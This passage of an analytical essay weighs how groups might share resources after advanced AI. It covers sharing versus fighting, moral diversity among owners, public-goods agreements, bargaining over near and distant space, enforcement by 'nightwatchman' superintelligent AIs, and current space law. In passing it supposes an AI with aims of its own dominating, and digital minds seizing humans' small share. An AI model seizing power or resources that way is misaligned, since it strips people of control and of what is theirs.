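Each percentage is also the chance of winning at which fighting is as good as sharing. A group with logarithmic values would need to be fairly confident of victory to fight, but a group with linear values would fight at any chance above 10%. Small errors of judgement are therefore much more dangerous among groups with linear values. If all ten groups put their own chance at 12%, they would all fight, although their chances can't add up to more than 100%. They would hold back only if the war would destroy more than a sixth of the islands.

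For groups with satiable values, the advantage of sharing over fighting depends on how many islands there are. If ten groups share ten islands equally, each gets one. If value rises steadily up to ten islands and then stops rising, one island gives a group a tenth of what it wants, which is no better than a 10% chance of winning all ten. An equal share of fifty islands gives each group half of what it wants, and an equal share of a hundred gives it everything, while fighting still offers only a 10% chance of winning.

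### When an equal share is too small

Some aims can't be achieved at all with less than a certain amount of resources. A patch of forest may be too small to keep its eagles alive, and half a spaceship can't fly. Suppose each of the ten groups needs 0.2 of an island to achieve anything, and there is only one island. If they divide it equally, each group gets 0.1 and all ten fail. If they instead draw lots for five plots of 0.2, each group has a 50% chance of success.

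| Total, in islands | Chance of success with equal shares | Drawing lots for plots of 0.2 | One winner takes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| 1.8 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 10% |

With 1.8 islands, an equal division still fails everyone, although there is enough for nine of the ten groups. With two islands, everyone can succeed and nobody needs to draw lots. With less than two, the proportional rule, the Talmud rule and the other standard rules for dividing too little would not help, because they all treat equal claims equally. With one island, for example, they would give each group 0.1 of an island, which is too little to be useful.

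Scarcity can justify leaving some groups with nothing, but it rarely justifies a single owner. When there are enough resources to meet at least two groups' aims, drawing lots for shares is better than fighting for everything. There would be room for just one winner only if each aim needed more than half of the total. Groups whose aims can wait might also take turns instead of drawing lots.

The groups that lose the draw could break the agreement, because they have nothing left to lose by doing so. They might accept the result if someone could enforce it or if they expected to win a later draw.

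Growth solves the problem in this example because the minimum is a fixed amount of land. It would not help a group that needed a fifth of all the land, however much there was, perhaps to defend itself against neighbours who were growing just as fast.

### Before anyone knows who will win

The ten groups had equal chances, so equal shares were a natural agreement. The insurance that Bostrom and colleagues recommend behind a veil of ignorance also relies on people not knowing who will come out ahead, but it doesn't require equal chances. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish two ways advanced AI could reshuffle wealth. In one, the future is like a lottery in which people who own more now hold more tickets. In the other, everyone draws a name from an urn and receives that person's wealth instead of their own.

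Suppose one person owns 91 units and nine others own one unit each. If they draw names from the urn, each person can expect ten units on average. An equal division would give everyone the same ten units without the risk, so anyone with diminishing returns should prefer it to the urn. But in a lottery for all hundred units, the rich person has a 91% chance of winning. That person might gladly exchange the lottery for a certain 91 units but would probably refuse ten. People who are uncertain who will win therefore have a reason to agree on shares in advance, but the shares will be equal only if their prospects are equal.

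People could try to insure themselves by spreading their investments. Bostrom and colleagues doubt this would be enough, since some companies work in secret or don't sell shares to the public, and wealth might shift too quickly for investors to follow. A collective scheme could also cover people with nothing to invest.

The same argument applies to power, as in their comparison between certain control of one's own life and a 10% chance of controlling ten lives. If the value of power grew with the square root of the number of lives, power over ten lives would be worth 3.2 times as much as power over one, so a 10% chance of it would be worth about a third as much as certain power over one. But people's own lives probably matter to them in a way that nine other lives don't, so the example supports guaranteed personal rights more than it supports equal shares of distant galaxies. One owner could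 hold all of those galaxies while everyone else kept control of their own lives, as long as that owner respected their rights.

Bostrom and colleagues also give a reason for sharing that doesn't depend on diminishing returns. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI still bears part of the risk that its development goes badly wrong, so they argue that fairness entitles her to part of the benefit if it goes well.

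### What one owner might do

Under a single owner, epsilon-magnanimity depends on that owner's generosity. If one person in twenty would be generous enough to provide it, a single owner chosen at random would have a 5% chance of doing so. If a hundred owners chosen at random held equal shares instead, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one was generous, and a hundredth of very large resources might be enough to provide everything the guarantee covers. If nineteen people in twenty were generous, a single owner would probably provide it, and adding more owners would help much less.

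A secure ruler might also behave better than past rulers. Many of them had reason to be cruel because they needed their subjects' labour or feared that a rival would kill them, and a ruler with loyal machines might have neither reason. But ruthless people may be more likely to win a struggle for absolute power.

A more ambitious hope is that any ruler who thought about ethics for long enough would reach the right conclusions. Forethought found that a surprising number of its draft readers believed this. They thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what makes a future valuable, coming to care about it and creating such a future. Advanced AI might help by settling factual disputes and pointing out errors in reasoning. It could also simulate what the ruler would think after millions of years of reflection, from many different starting points.

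Forethought doubts that this would be enough. People with very different moral views agree today that health and wealth are good, but this is partly because both help with almost any aim. As technology improves, their aims could lead them further apart. For example, a life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might contain few meaningful preferences, so someone who thinks well-being consists in satisfying preferences would consider it a poor life. Forethought compares moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot, who will still be close together after ten metres but could be very far apart after a hundred miles.

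Some of today's agreement also comes from social pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Nobody could put such pressure on an absolute ruler. Other moral progress happened because mistreated groups protested or went on strike, but chickens can't do either, and engineers could design digital minds that never complained.

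Whether reflection leads everyone to the same moral views may depend on whether there are moral facts. If there are, Forethought expects them to seem strange to most people. A ruler could learn them without caring, or avoid learning them for fear of having to act on them. If there are no moral facts, people who start with different intuitions have little reason to end up agreeing. Even two people who want as much happiness as possible could disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently.

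These arguments are a serious problem for anyone who thinks that only a narrow range of futures is close to ideal, but less of one for groups with modest aims. The Wardens, for example, only need a ruler who will leave them some forest, even if that ruler hasn't discovered the whole truth about ethics.

### Values that may be missing among the few

If people don't all reach the same conclusions, it matters who is among the owners. *The value of moral diversity* presents a model in which most people are content with resources near Earth and care little about distant galaxies. A few altruists want those galaxies for the best possible societies, and a few rivals want them for something incompatible. Only these two groups divide the galaxies, in proportion to their numbers.

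Suppose that one person in 10,000 is an altruist and one in 10,000 is a rival. The second column of the table gives the expected value of the future by the altruists' standards, as a percentage of the best possible. The last column gives the expected value if, in addition, one person in 100,000 is a "destroyer" who would ruin everything for everyone if given power.

| Number of owners | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
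|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.002% |

A group of only a hundred owners probably includes no altruists. Once there are enough owners to include some altruists and rivals, the expected value levels off at half, since the two are equally common. Adding more owners after that doesn't raise the expected value, but it increases the chance that one of them is a destroyer.

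The true rates are very uncertain. *The value of moral diversity* puts the share of altruists somewhere between one person in four and one in a million. Given this uncertainty and the benefits of cooperation among many owners, it suggests that between 10,000 and a million owners would be best. It also describes the risk that one person could destroy everything as rather unlikely, because the other owners would probably see the danger and demand safeguards before letting anyone settle far away.

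The model assumes that owners differ from each other as much as randomly chosen people do. A group that seized power together would probably be much more alike. A hundred officials from the same government might therefore hold fewer distinct moral views than a dozen randomly chosen people, and counting owners would exaggerate how well they represented everyone else.

Owners can also improve each other's thinking. A sole ruler's advisers might all depend on the ruler's favour and be afraid to disagree. *The value of moral diversity* predicts that going from one owner to tens or hundreds would bring most of the benefit of honest disagreement, provided the owners talk to each other and don't retreat into circles of flatterers. Someone with an unusual view might also develop the best case for it and persuade the rest. But a few curious owners could have AI explore every known moral view and invent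 new ones, which would make it less important for each view to have a powerful supporter.

### Paying for what everyone wants a little

Having more owners can change what gets built even if none of them is especially altruistic. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can use it for a private project, such as simulations of themselves, or for flourishing civilisations that all the owners would value. Each owner values a galaxy used for their own project a thousand times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisations, and doesn't care about anyone else's private project. Both values increase linearly with the number of galaxies.

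If each person decides alone, everyone chooses a private project and gets one unit of value. If they all switch to the common good, each person gets a thousandth of a unit from each of the million galaxies, or a thousand units in total. Everyone is then a thousand times better off by their own standards, even though they all gave up the private projects they wanted most.

The table keeps the number of galaxies at a million and changes only the number of owners.

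| Number of equal owners | Value to each owner of private projects | Value to each owner if all switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

A single owner would lose by switching, a thousand owners would break even, and any larger number would gain. Doubling the number of galaxies would double every value in the table, so it would not make switching more attractive. In this example, the benefit of cooperation comes entirely from dividing ownership among many people.

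The amount of wealth matters more once people also want ordinary comforts. Forethought extends the example of the person who spends $400 on comforts and everything else on a linear good by supposing that ten billion people have these preferences. Each also values a dollar spent on a common good one five-billionth as much as a dollar spent on their own linear good. A sole ruler with $100 trillion would spend nothing on the common good, and neither would ten billion people with $10,000 each if they each decided alone.

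But if they all agreed to contribute, each person's dollar would bring ten billion dollars to the common good, and so would be worth twice as much to them as a dollar spent on their private good. Each would then spend $100 on comforts and $9,900 on the common good. If they had only $100 each, they would spend it all on comforts, and with $1,000 each, they would give 90% to the common good. So growth can greatly increase spending on shared aims, but in this example only when many people own the wealth and can make an agreement.

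Forethought concludes that people's shared aims may matter more than how selfish they are, since even a weak shared preference can end up directing most of their spending. The shared aim could be a bad one, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively. Forethought also worries that people might leave large parts of space as nature reserves, which it would regard as worthless but the Wardens would value.

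Smaller groups may also prefer to cooperate among themselves. Suppose a nationalist values spending that benefits the nation a hundred times as much as spending on the good of all. The nationalist would then value an agreement among a billion fellow citizens ten times as much as one among all ten billion people on Earth.

### Getting everyone to pay

Each of the million owners would do slightly better by keeping a private project while the others contribute. If 999,999 switch and one doesn't, that person gets about 1,001 units instead of 1,000. The gain is only a tenth of one per cent, but every owner has the same reason to hold out, and if they all do, each gets one unit. Economists call this the *free-rider problem*. It is especially hard to solve for a moral public good, because nobody can stop people who didn't contribute from being glad it exists.

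Governments usually solve this problem by taxing everyone. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely while keeping one or a few governments that can tax people for goods they vote for. This approach has drawbacks. A majority can tax people for things they don't value, and people would be tempted to seize a government strong enough to tax a million galaxies. Distance would also make taxes harder to collect, so owners might need to commit their contributions before they left.

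People could try a voluntary contract that takes effect only if enough of them sign. If it requires everyone's signature, one stubborn or confused person can block it. If it requires fewer, people may refuse to sign in the hope that others will. Forethought models a thousand people who value a dollar spent on the common good 1% as much as a dollar spent on themselves. The contract asks each signer for a dollar and takes effect if at least 90% sign. At that threshold, each signer would get $9 worth of value for a dollar, but the contract has only about a 33% chance of success.

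Larger groups can do much better or much worse, depending on how much their members value the common good. With 100 million people who value the common good at 0.1% of private spending, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it at 0.001%, the contract almost never succeeds, even though each signer would get $900 of value for a dollar.

Forethought also cites a 2010 proof by Saijo and Yamato that, for some kinds of one-time agreement, no voluntary scheme can guarantee that everyone will contribute. Agreements with several rounds, in which people could see who had already contributed, might work better.

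Advanced technology could make free-riding harder, but it could also make it easier. If people could change their own values, someone might choose to stop caring about the common good so that nobody would ask them to contribute, knowing that others would still provide what they used to want. The organisers could respond by asking everyone who had ever cared about it to contribute. But they would have to check people's past values and announce this rule before anyone had changed their values.

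### When a sole ruler would pay more

With some preferences, dividing ownership doesn't help the common good. The table compares how much of 1,000 units would go to the common good under a sole ruler and under a hundred equal owners. In the first row, people value the common good a fiftieth as much as their private projects. In the second, value rises with the square root of spending on each, and people give the common good a tenth as much weight as private projects. In the third, one unit satisfies a person's private wants, and each unit spent on the common good adds 0.005 times as much value as a unit of private spending below that limit.

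| Preferences | Sole ruler | A hundred owners, no agreement | A hundred owners who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in both | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Square root in both | 1% | 0.01% | 50% |
| Private wants full at one unit | 99.9% | 90% | 90% |
| A fixed tenth for the common good | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With square-root preferences, a hundred people who can't agree spend much less on the common good than a ruler would. The ruler has so much that further private spending adds little, while each of the hundred still benefits a lot from it. If the hundred can agree, they spend more on the common good than the ruler would. An agreement doesn't change what people give if they always spend a fixed share of their wealth, because they would give the same amount however much good it did.

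In the third row, the ruler spends more on the common good because only one person's private wants come first. The other ninety-nine people may get nothing for themselves, so this hardly favours the ruler unless the common good is all that matters. The difference shrinks as resources grow. With a hundred units, a hundred owners would spend nothing on the common good, while a ruler would spend 99%. With a million units, the hundred owners would spend 99.99% on it.

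### Rulers who decide alike

A sole ruler on Earth has nobody to make an agreement with, but an argument called *evidential cooperation in large worlds* might still give that ruler a reason to fund the common good. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, describes it as cooperation with similar agents who have different values and live in parts of a large universe that can't affect each other. If the universe is large enough, it may contain many other rulers who make decisions in much the same way. If our ruler chooses the common good, that is evidence that the others do too, although it doesn't cause them to. Our ruler cares about flourishing civilisations anywhere, but not about the other rulers' private projects. According to Forethought, the choice therefore depends on the ratio of similar rulers who share our ruler's common values to those who share the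 private values. If that ratio is more than a thousand to one, the common good is the better choice even for someone who values a private project a thousand times as much. Free-riding would not work, because a decision to hold out would be evidence that the others were holding out too.

This argument would appeal only to a ruler who accepts that a choice can be worth making because it is evidence of what others will do, even if it has no influence on them. It also requires that the rulers who decide alike want different things for themselves. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents' decisions may be linked much more closely to those of agents who already share their values than to those of other agents. If nearly all the rulers who decided like ours also wanted the same private project, choosing that project would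 be evidence that they were building it too, and our ruler would have little reason to give it up.

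## Agreements for sharing

Groups that still live on the same planet can sign an agreement before anyone leaves, so they don't have to guess how the others will decide. The easiest agreement to reach would give each group the kind of resources it cares about most.

### Near resources and distant ones

*Stratified Utopia* describes a future in which the universe is divided into shells around Earth. Nearby resources go to values tied to Earth and human life, and distant galaxies go to values that depend on scale. On Earth, people still work ordinary jobs and go to parties, but there are no factory farms or extreme poverty. Further out, people live for centuries or inside simulations, and the most distant galaxies hold whatever arrangement of matter produces the most value.

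The essay supports this with a small bargaining problem, restated here with islands. The Wardens value the home island at 100 points and all the distant islands together at 1, while the Planters value them the other way round. If they can't agree, they split everything in half.

| Division | Wardens' points | Planters' points | Product of the two gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of everything each | 50.5 | 50.5 | 0 |
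| Wardens get home, Planters get the rest | 100 | 100 | 2,450 |
| The same, but Wardens also get a tenth of the distant islands | 100.1 | 90 | 1,959 |
| Planters get home, Wardens get the rest | 1 | 1 | Both lose |

The Nash bargain picks the second row, where that product is largest. The *Kalai-Smorodinsky* rule picks it too. That rule gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could make without leaving the other worse off. Here that fraction is 99%.

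The two rules give different answers if one side is stronger. If the Planters could get 90% of everything without a deal, the Nash bargain would still leave the whole home island to the Wardens. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would give the Planters about 7% of it, so the Wardens would lose seven points and the Planters would gain less than a tenth of a point. The Nash bargain would leave the Wardens the whole island unless the Planters could expect more than 98% of everything without a deal. At 99%, it would give the Planters about half of the island.

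This kind of deal requires abundant resources. In the next table, the Wardens care only about nearby land, and the Planters value every hectare equally, wherever it is.

| Distant land for each unit of near land | Planters' share of what they want, if divided by kind | The same, if everyone gets half of everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 50% |
| 99 | 99% | 50% |

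In every row, the division by kind gives the Wardens everything they want. The Planters gain from it only if there is more distant land than near land, so they would have no reason to accept it on a planet that nobody can leave. If they could settle the rest of the Milky Way, they would give up only about one star in 250 billion by leaving the solar system to the Wardens.

According to the essay, other civilisations might leave humanity with only 100,000 to 30 million galaxies, which could be too few to satisfy everyday values. A shortage seems unlikely, since even 100,000 galaxies would provide about three million stars for each person now alive.

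### How likely the division is

A deal that suits both sides may still never happen. *Stratified Utopia* relies on four premises and gives rough odds for each.

| Premise | Odds | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Resources go to the values that want them most | 75% | Humanity dies out before dividing anything |
| Both kinds of values have similar influence at the time | 50% | One side dominates, or an AI with aims of its own does |
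| They still want different resources | 45% | Everyday wants grow until they include galaxies |
| The division lasts | 30% | One side changes its mind and seizes the other's share |

Multiplying the odds gives about 5%. The author calls this calculation naive and says further thought could easily change it. Leaving out the last premise raises the result to 17%, so on these numbers the division, if it happens, is more likely to collapse than to last. The second premise may be stricter than necessary, because the Nash bargain gives the same result even when one side is much weaker, though weakness would matter more in a war.

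One reader objected that the essay starts from an attractive future and works backwards to the arguments for it. The author accepted this and put the chance at perhaps 5% to 10%. The same reader expected a war over the universe to end with one winner taking everything, rather than the division the essay predicts. A winner with linear values would indeed slightly prefer to have the home island as well, and would leave it alone only if taking it weren't worth it.

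Another objection is that some people's ideal worlds are worse than nothing to others. One person might see wild nature as full of suffering, while another might find it torture to live in an environment managed entirely by AI. The author replies that people who worry about wild animals usually care about scale, so they would mainly want the distant galaxies. But the author has no good answer for someone who cares only about whether there is any suffering on Earth.

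People who want to stay near Earth may also disagree with each other. A reader asked whether those who wanted to live forever or have mechanical bodies would have to leave. The author thought bargaining could plausibly lead to this, unless the neighbours didn't mind. Alternatively, everyone might stay on Earth as a traditional human and have millions of copies in space.

The essay also proposes blocking information from the outer shells, so that ordinary life on Earth doesn't seem trivial. People on Earth would then not know that others had much better lives, so it is hard to say that they had agreed to the arrangement. As a partial remedy, the essay suggests offering them a move outwards when they die.

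### Promises made before anyone has won

Dividing resources by kind does little for groups that want the same ones. These groups can still promise each other shares while nobody knows who will win. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that the United States could promise to share power and benefits if China let it develop superintelligent AI alone. It argues that this would serve American interests, because 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie.

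Whether that is true depends on how the value each group gets changes with the amount of resources it has. Suppose the Planters and the Wardens start with half a unit each and compete for all the growth. The Planters have an 80% chance of winning, and the loser keeps its original half unit. The table shows the smallest guaranteed share of the new total that each group would accept instead of competing.

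| New total | Planters, logarithmic | Wardens, logarithmic | Planters, linear | Wardens, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 38% | 60% | 40% |
| 10 | 53% | 9% | 77% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 22% | 0.2% | 80% | 20% |

With logarithmic values and thousandfold growth, the Planters would accept as little as 22% and the Wardens 0.2%, so a wide range of deals would benefit both. With linear values, the smallest shares they would accept always add up to 100%, because an 80% share is worth no more to a group than an 80% chance of getting everything. Neither group then gains from a promise to share unless competing would destroy something or they have something to trade.

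A wide range of acceptable deals also gives the two groups more to argue about. If both have logarithmic values, the Wardens would do better with a promise of either 1% or 50% than by competing, so the Planters would presumably offer 1%.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives specific figures for such a promise. *AGI* here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. A group of democratic countries would develop it together and ban the most advanced training elsewhere on their territory. The United States would own 52% of the project, the other founding members would together own 15%, and later investors could buy 23%. The remaining 10% would go to all countries in good standing, half split equally and half by population. A country outside the project would qualify by agreeing not to train the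 most advanced models.

If the project's shares came to represent an economy a thousand times the size of today's, that 10% would be worth a hundred times what the world now produces. If the economy grew by only half, the 10% would be worth 15% of today's output. A promised percentage is therefore easy to agree to, because it costs little if the wealth never arrives, but for the same reason it doesn't guarantee anyone a decent life. A promised fixed amount does guarantee one, as long as there is enough to pay it. If there isn't, the groups again have too little to divide.

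The United States could make most of this project's decisions alone, since it would have a majority of the votes. Important decisions, such as what aims to give the AI, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. To stop the United States from taking over completely, half of the data centres would be in other countries, and the leaders of every founding member could shut the centres down. Forethought expects many of these details to be wrong, but thinks a concrete draft would be useful if political opinion suddenly changed.

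People also disagree about whether owners should be able to sell the shares they receive. The research group AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* to recommend how governments should handle advanced AI. According to *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, the scenario's plan for space would distribute claims widely and might make people wait before selling them. The post proposes banning sales altogether, citing post-Soviet Russia, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners took control within a decade.

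A complete ban would also prevent the trades that produce a division by kind. A Warden with a share in a distant galaxy could not exchange it for more forest near home. Letting people swap pieces of space, but not sell them for money, would allow that trade and still make it harder to buy up shares from people who didn't know what their shares were worth.

### Keeping the bargain

The value of a share depends on whether its owner can keep it. *On Owning Galaxies* rejects the idea that shares in AI companies will one day buy moons and galaxies, on the grounds that property rights are unlikely to survive such a transformation.

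Shulman and Bostrom see the same weakness in their proposal to give digital minds 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. Taking the humans' share would increase the digital minds' own by only about 0.01%. If the digital minds valued resources linearly, a one in ten thousand risk of losing everything would be enough to deter them. But humans would need some way to create even that small risk, and a larger total of resources wouldn't give them one.

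The protection also has to be fair to the digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom hold that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, regardless of what they are made of or how they came to exist. This doesn't rule out reserving a share for humans, since societies already support minorities with expensive needs. Shulman and Bostrom's examples include the elderly, the disabled and the British royal family.

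Distance makes any bargain harder to enforce. In an example from Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), Earl on Earth agrees to run minds that feel only pleasure, and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy agrees to run copies of Earl in return. If Andy cheats, Earl might not find out for two million years, and will have kept his side of the deal all that time. Even then, Earl may not be able to tell, because a computer running copies of him may look much like any other from a distance.

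Forethought cites an observation that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive. Light reaches Neptune in about four hours but takes more than four years to reach the nearest star. Ordinary governments might therefore be enough if humanity could reach only the solar system, but probably not if it could reach other stars.

Easy defence would not solve the problem. Forethought describes three harms that a single rogue star system could do even if nobody could conquer anyone else:

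- It could start a race for unclaimed resources that wastes much of them, although Forethought is unsure how large this waste would be.
- It could destroy everyone within reach. One speculative way is to trigger *vacuum decay*, a change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy every particle in its path. Forethought cites an estimate of about 25% that the most advanced possible technology could do this deliberately.
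- It could create suffering on a vast scale, and the defences that kept its neighbours safe from attack would also keep them from stopping it.

Abundance makes these dangers worse, because it allows more settlements. If each star system had a one in a billion chance of going rogue, there would be a 0.1% chance of at least one among a million systems and a 63% chance among a billion. A galaxy of 250 billion could expect 250 of them. (If vacuum decay is physically impossible, no number of rogue systems could cause it.)

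Forethought proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI called a *nightwatchman*, after Nozick's term for a state that only protects people's rights and enforces their contracts. The nightwatchman would stay more powerful than anyone else in the colony. It would stop people from seizing what belongs to others, creating extreme suffering or building anything that could destroy the universe. It would also prevent further probes from leaving without a copy of itself. Otherwise, settlers could live however they liked. Earl and Andy could ask the nightwatchmen in their galaxies to check that both were keeping their promises.

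For the plan to work, the expected number of failures across all settlements would have to be well below one. With 10²² star systems, each nightwatchman would need to have less than a one in 10²² chance of ever failing. Identical nightwatchmen might all have the same flaw, but using many different designs would increase the chance that at least one was faulty. The nightwatchmen would also need to watch every large industrial site, and perhaps more.

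This would be an unusual mix of inclusive and concentrated futures. Many groups would own the resources, but a single code, backed by overwhelming force, would apply everywhere. If the code were bad and hard to change, nobody could escape it. Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow set of rules. It also suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried the galaxies out of each other's reach. After that, a disaster in one galaxy could not spread to the others, but people could still create suffering in their own.

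### What space law says now

The main agreement on who can own what in space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. It opens space to everyone and bans "national appropriation" of the Moon and other celestial bodies, whether by claiming sovereignty, using them or any other means. Marcuzzi and Terzi point out in *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) that the treaty has no enforcement mechanism and gives nobody authority over commercial disputes.

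*Star Wars*, a 2025 essay from the British think tank Common Wealth, describes two disputes about the ban. The first is whether it applies only to states or also to companies and individuals. The second is whether it covers only land, in which case a company could own ore once it had dug it up.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 goes further by calling for an international system to manage the Moon's resources, with an "equitable sharing" of the benefits among the countries that join. O'Brien's *Beyond UNISPACE* notes that the agreement doesn't set detailed rules for mining but requires its members to create them when the need arises. The biggest space powers never took part, according to *Space governance*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

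Some countries have made their own rules instead. A 2015 US law gives American citizens the right to sell resources they extract in space, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have also passed laws on space mining. A United Nations working group is slowly discussing the legal questions.

The United States has also promoted the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring space. Eight countries signed in October 2020 (SpacePolicyOnline, *Latvia and Jordan Join Artemis Accords*, 2026), and Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026 (Shaw, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*, 2026). The signatories affirm that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, objects that extraction implies some kind of ownership, and that the Outer Space Treaty forbids appropriation "by means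 of use". China and Russia have not signed, and have a rival lunar research station programme with its own rules.

The distinction between owning a place and owning what is extracted from it makes sense for a few tonnes of lunar ice, but it would mean little if machines could take apart a whole planet, as they do to Mercury in Armstrong and Sandberg's model. A company that did this would own all of Mercury's mass without ever having claimed the planet. Forethought therefore recommends rules for today's small projects that would still give good results for enormous ones.

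At present, Forethought expects resources to be divided by "seizers keepers", under which whoever takes them first holds them indefinitely. Few could compete on those terms. Marcuzzi and Terzi calculate that SpaceX alone launched nearly 80% of all mass that reached orbit in 2025, up from less than 10% in 2014. They compare such companies to the East India Companies, which European states allowed to trade, govern and wage war in places the states did not control themselves. A government that depends on one company in a contest with foreign rivals has little reason to restrain it, and Marcuzzi and Terzi find that reform of the East India Companies usually came only after a crisis.

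### Settling the division now or later

Marcuzzi and Terzi conclude that governments should make rules early, before companies' habits become accepted practice. 80,000 Hours says that agreement may be easier on distant questions than on urgent ones. A government that doesn't expect to exist in ten thousand years gives up little by promising to share another galaxy, and can use the promise to show goodwill. But a promise that requires no sacrifice now may be easy to break once the galaxy is within reach.

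One argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows what a good division would look like. Forethought lists some open questions, including whether future generations and digital minds should get shares, how much of space to leave as nature reserves, and what owners may do with their property. A permanent answer now could be badly wrong. Early rules might also have no effect, because later governments could replace them.

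Forethought therefore favours rules with an end date. One precedent is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Rules could also take effect only after a specified event, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's.

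A 20-year ban on leaving the solar system would put only about 60 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies out of reach, but the balance of power could change in the meantime. If the Planters expect to be much stronger in 20 years, they will accept equal shares until then and demand more when the agreement ends. The Wardens would do better to insist on a permanent agreement now. Repeated renewals also bring back the problem with Drexler's model, in which a series of small decisions makes a grab more tempting than a single large decision would.

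What happens if talks fail may therefore matter more than the end date. If the rules lapse and whoever arrives first can take everything, the stronger side gains by letting the talks fail. If the ban on new claims continues until everyone agrees on a replacement, the stronger side gains nothing by stalling unless it is willing to break the ban openly. But that rule would also let any country block settlement forever.

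Another possibility is to hand out resources in stages. *AI 2040: Plan A* considers distributing 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. If each wait were ten times as long as the one before, the last tenth would remain unassigned for ten billion years, by which time most of the galaxies now within reach would be out of reach. The post that criticises the scenario proposes instead to assign everything within 1,000 light-years first and more distant shells later, one at a time. In the comments, a reader objects that people could copy themselves to claim more in later rounds, and the author replies that copies could count as one claimant.

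A compromise would fix the small shares permanently and leave the rest undecided. If a hundred groups were each promised ten islands and there turned out to be a million, the promises would cover only 1,000 of them, so there would be little to regret if the shares were slightly too generous. Dividing the other 999,000 would be much harder, but the groups could postpone it as long as nobody claimed any in the meantime. For the stars, rules against such claims would have to be in place before the first probe capable of starting a race leaves the solar system, because anything sent after it might never catch up.
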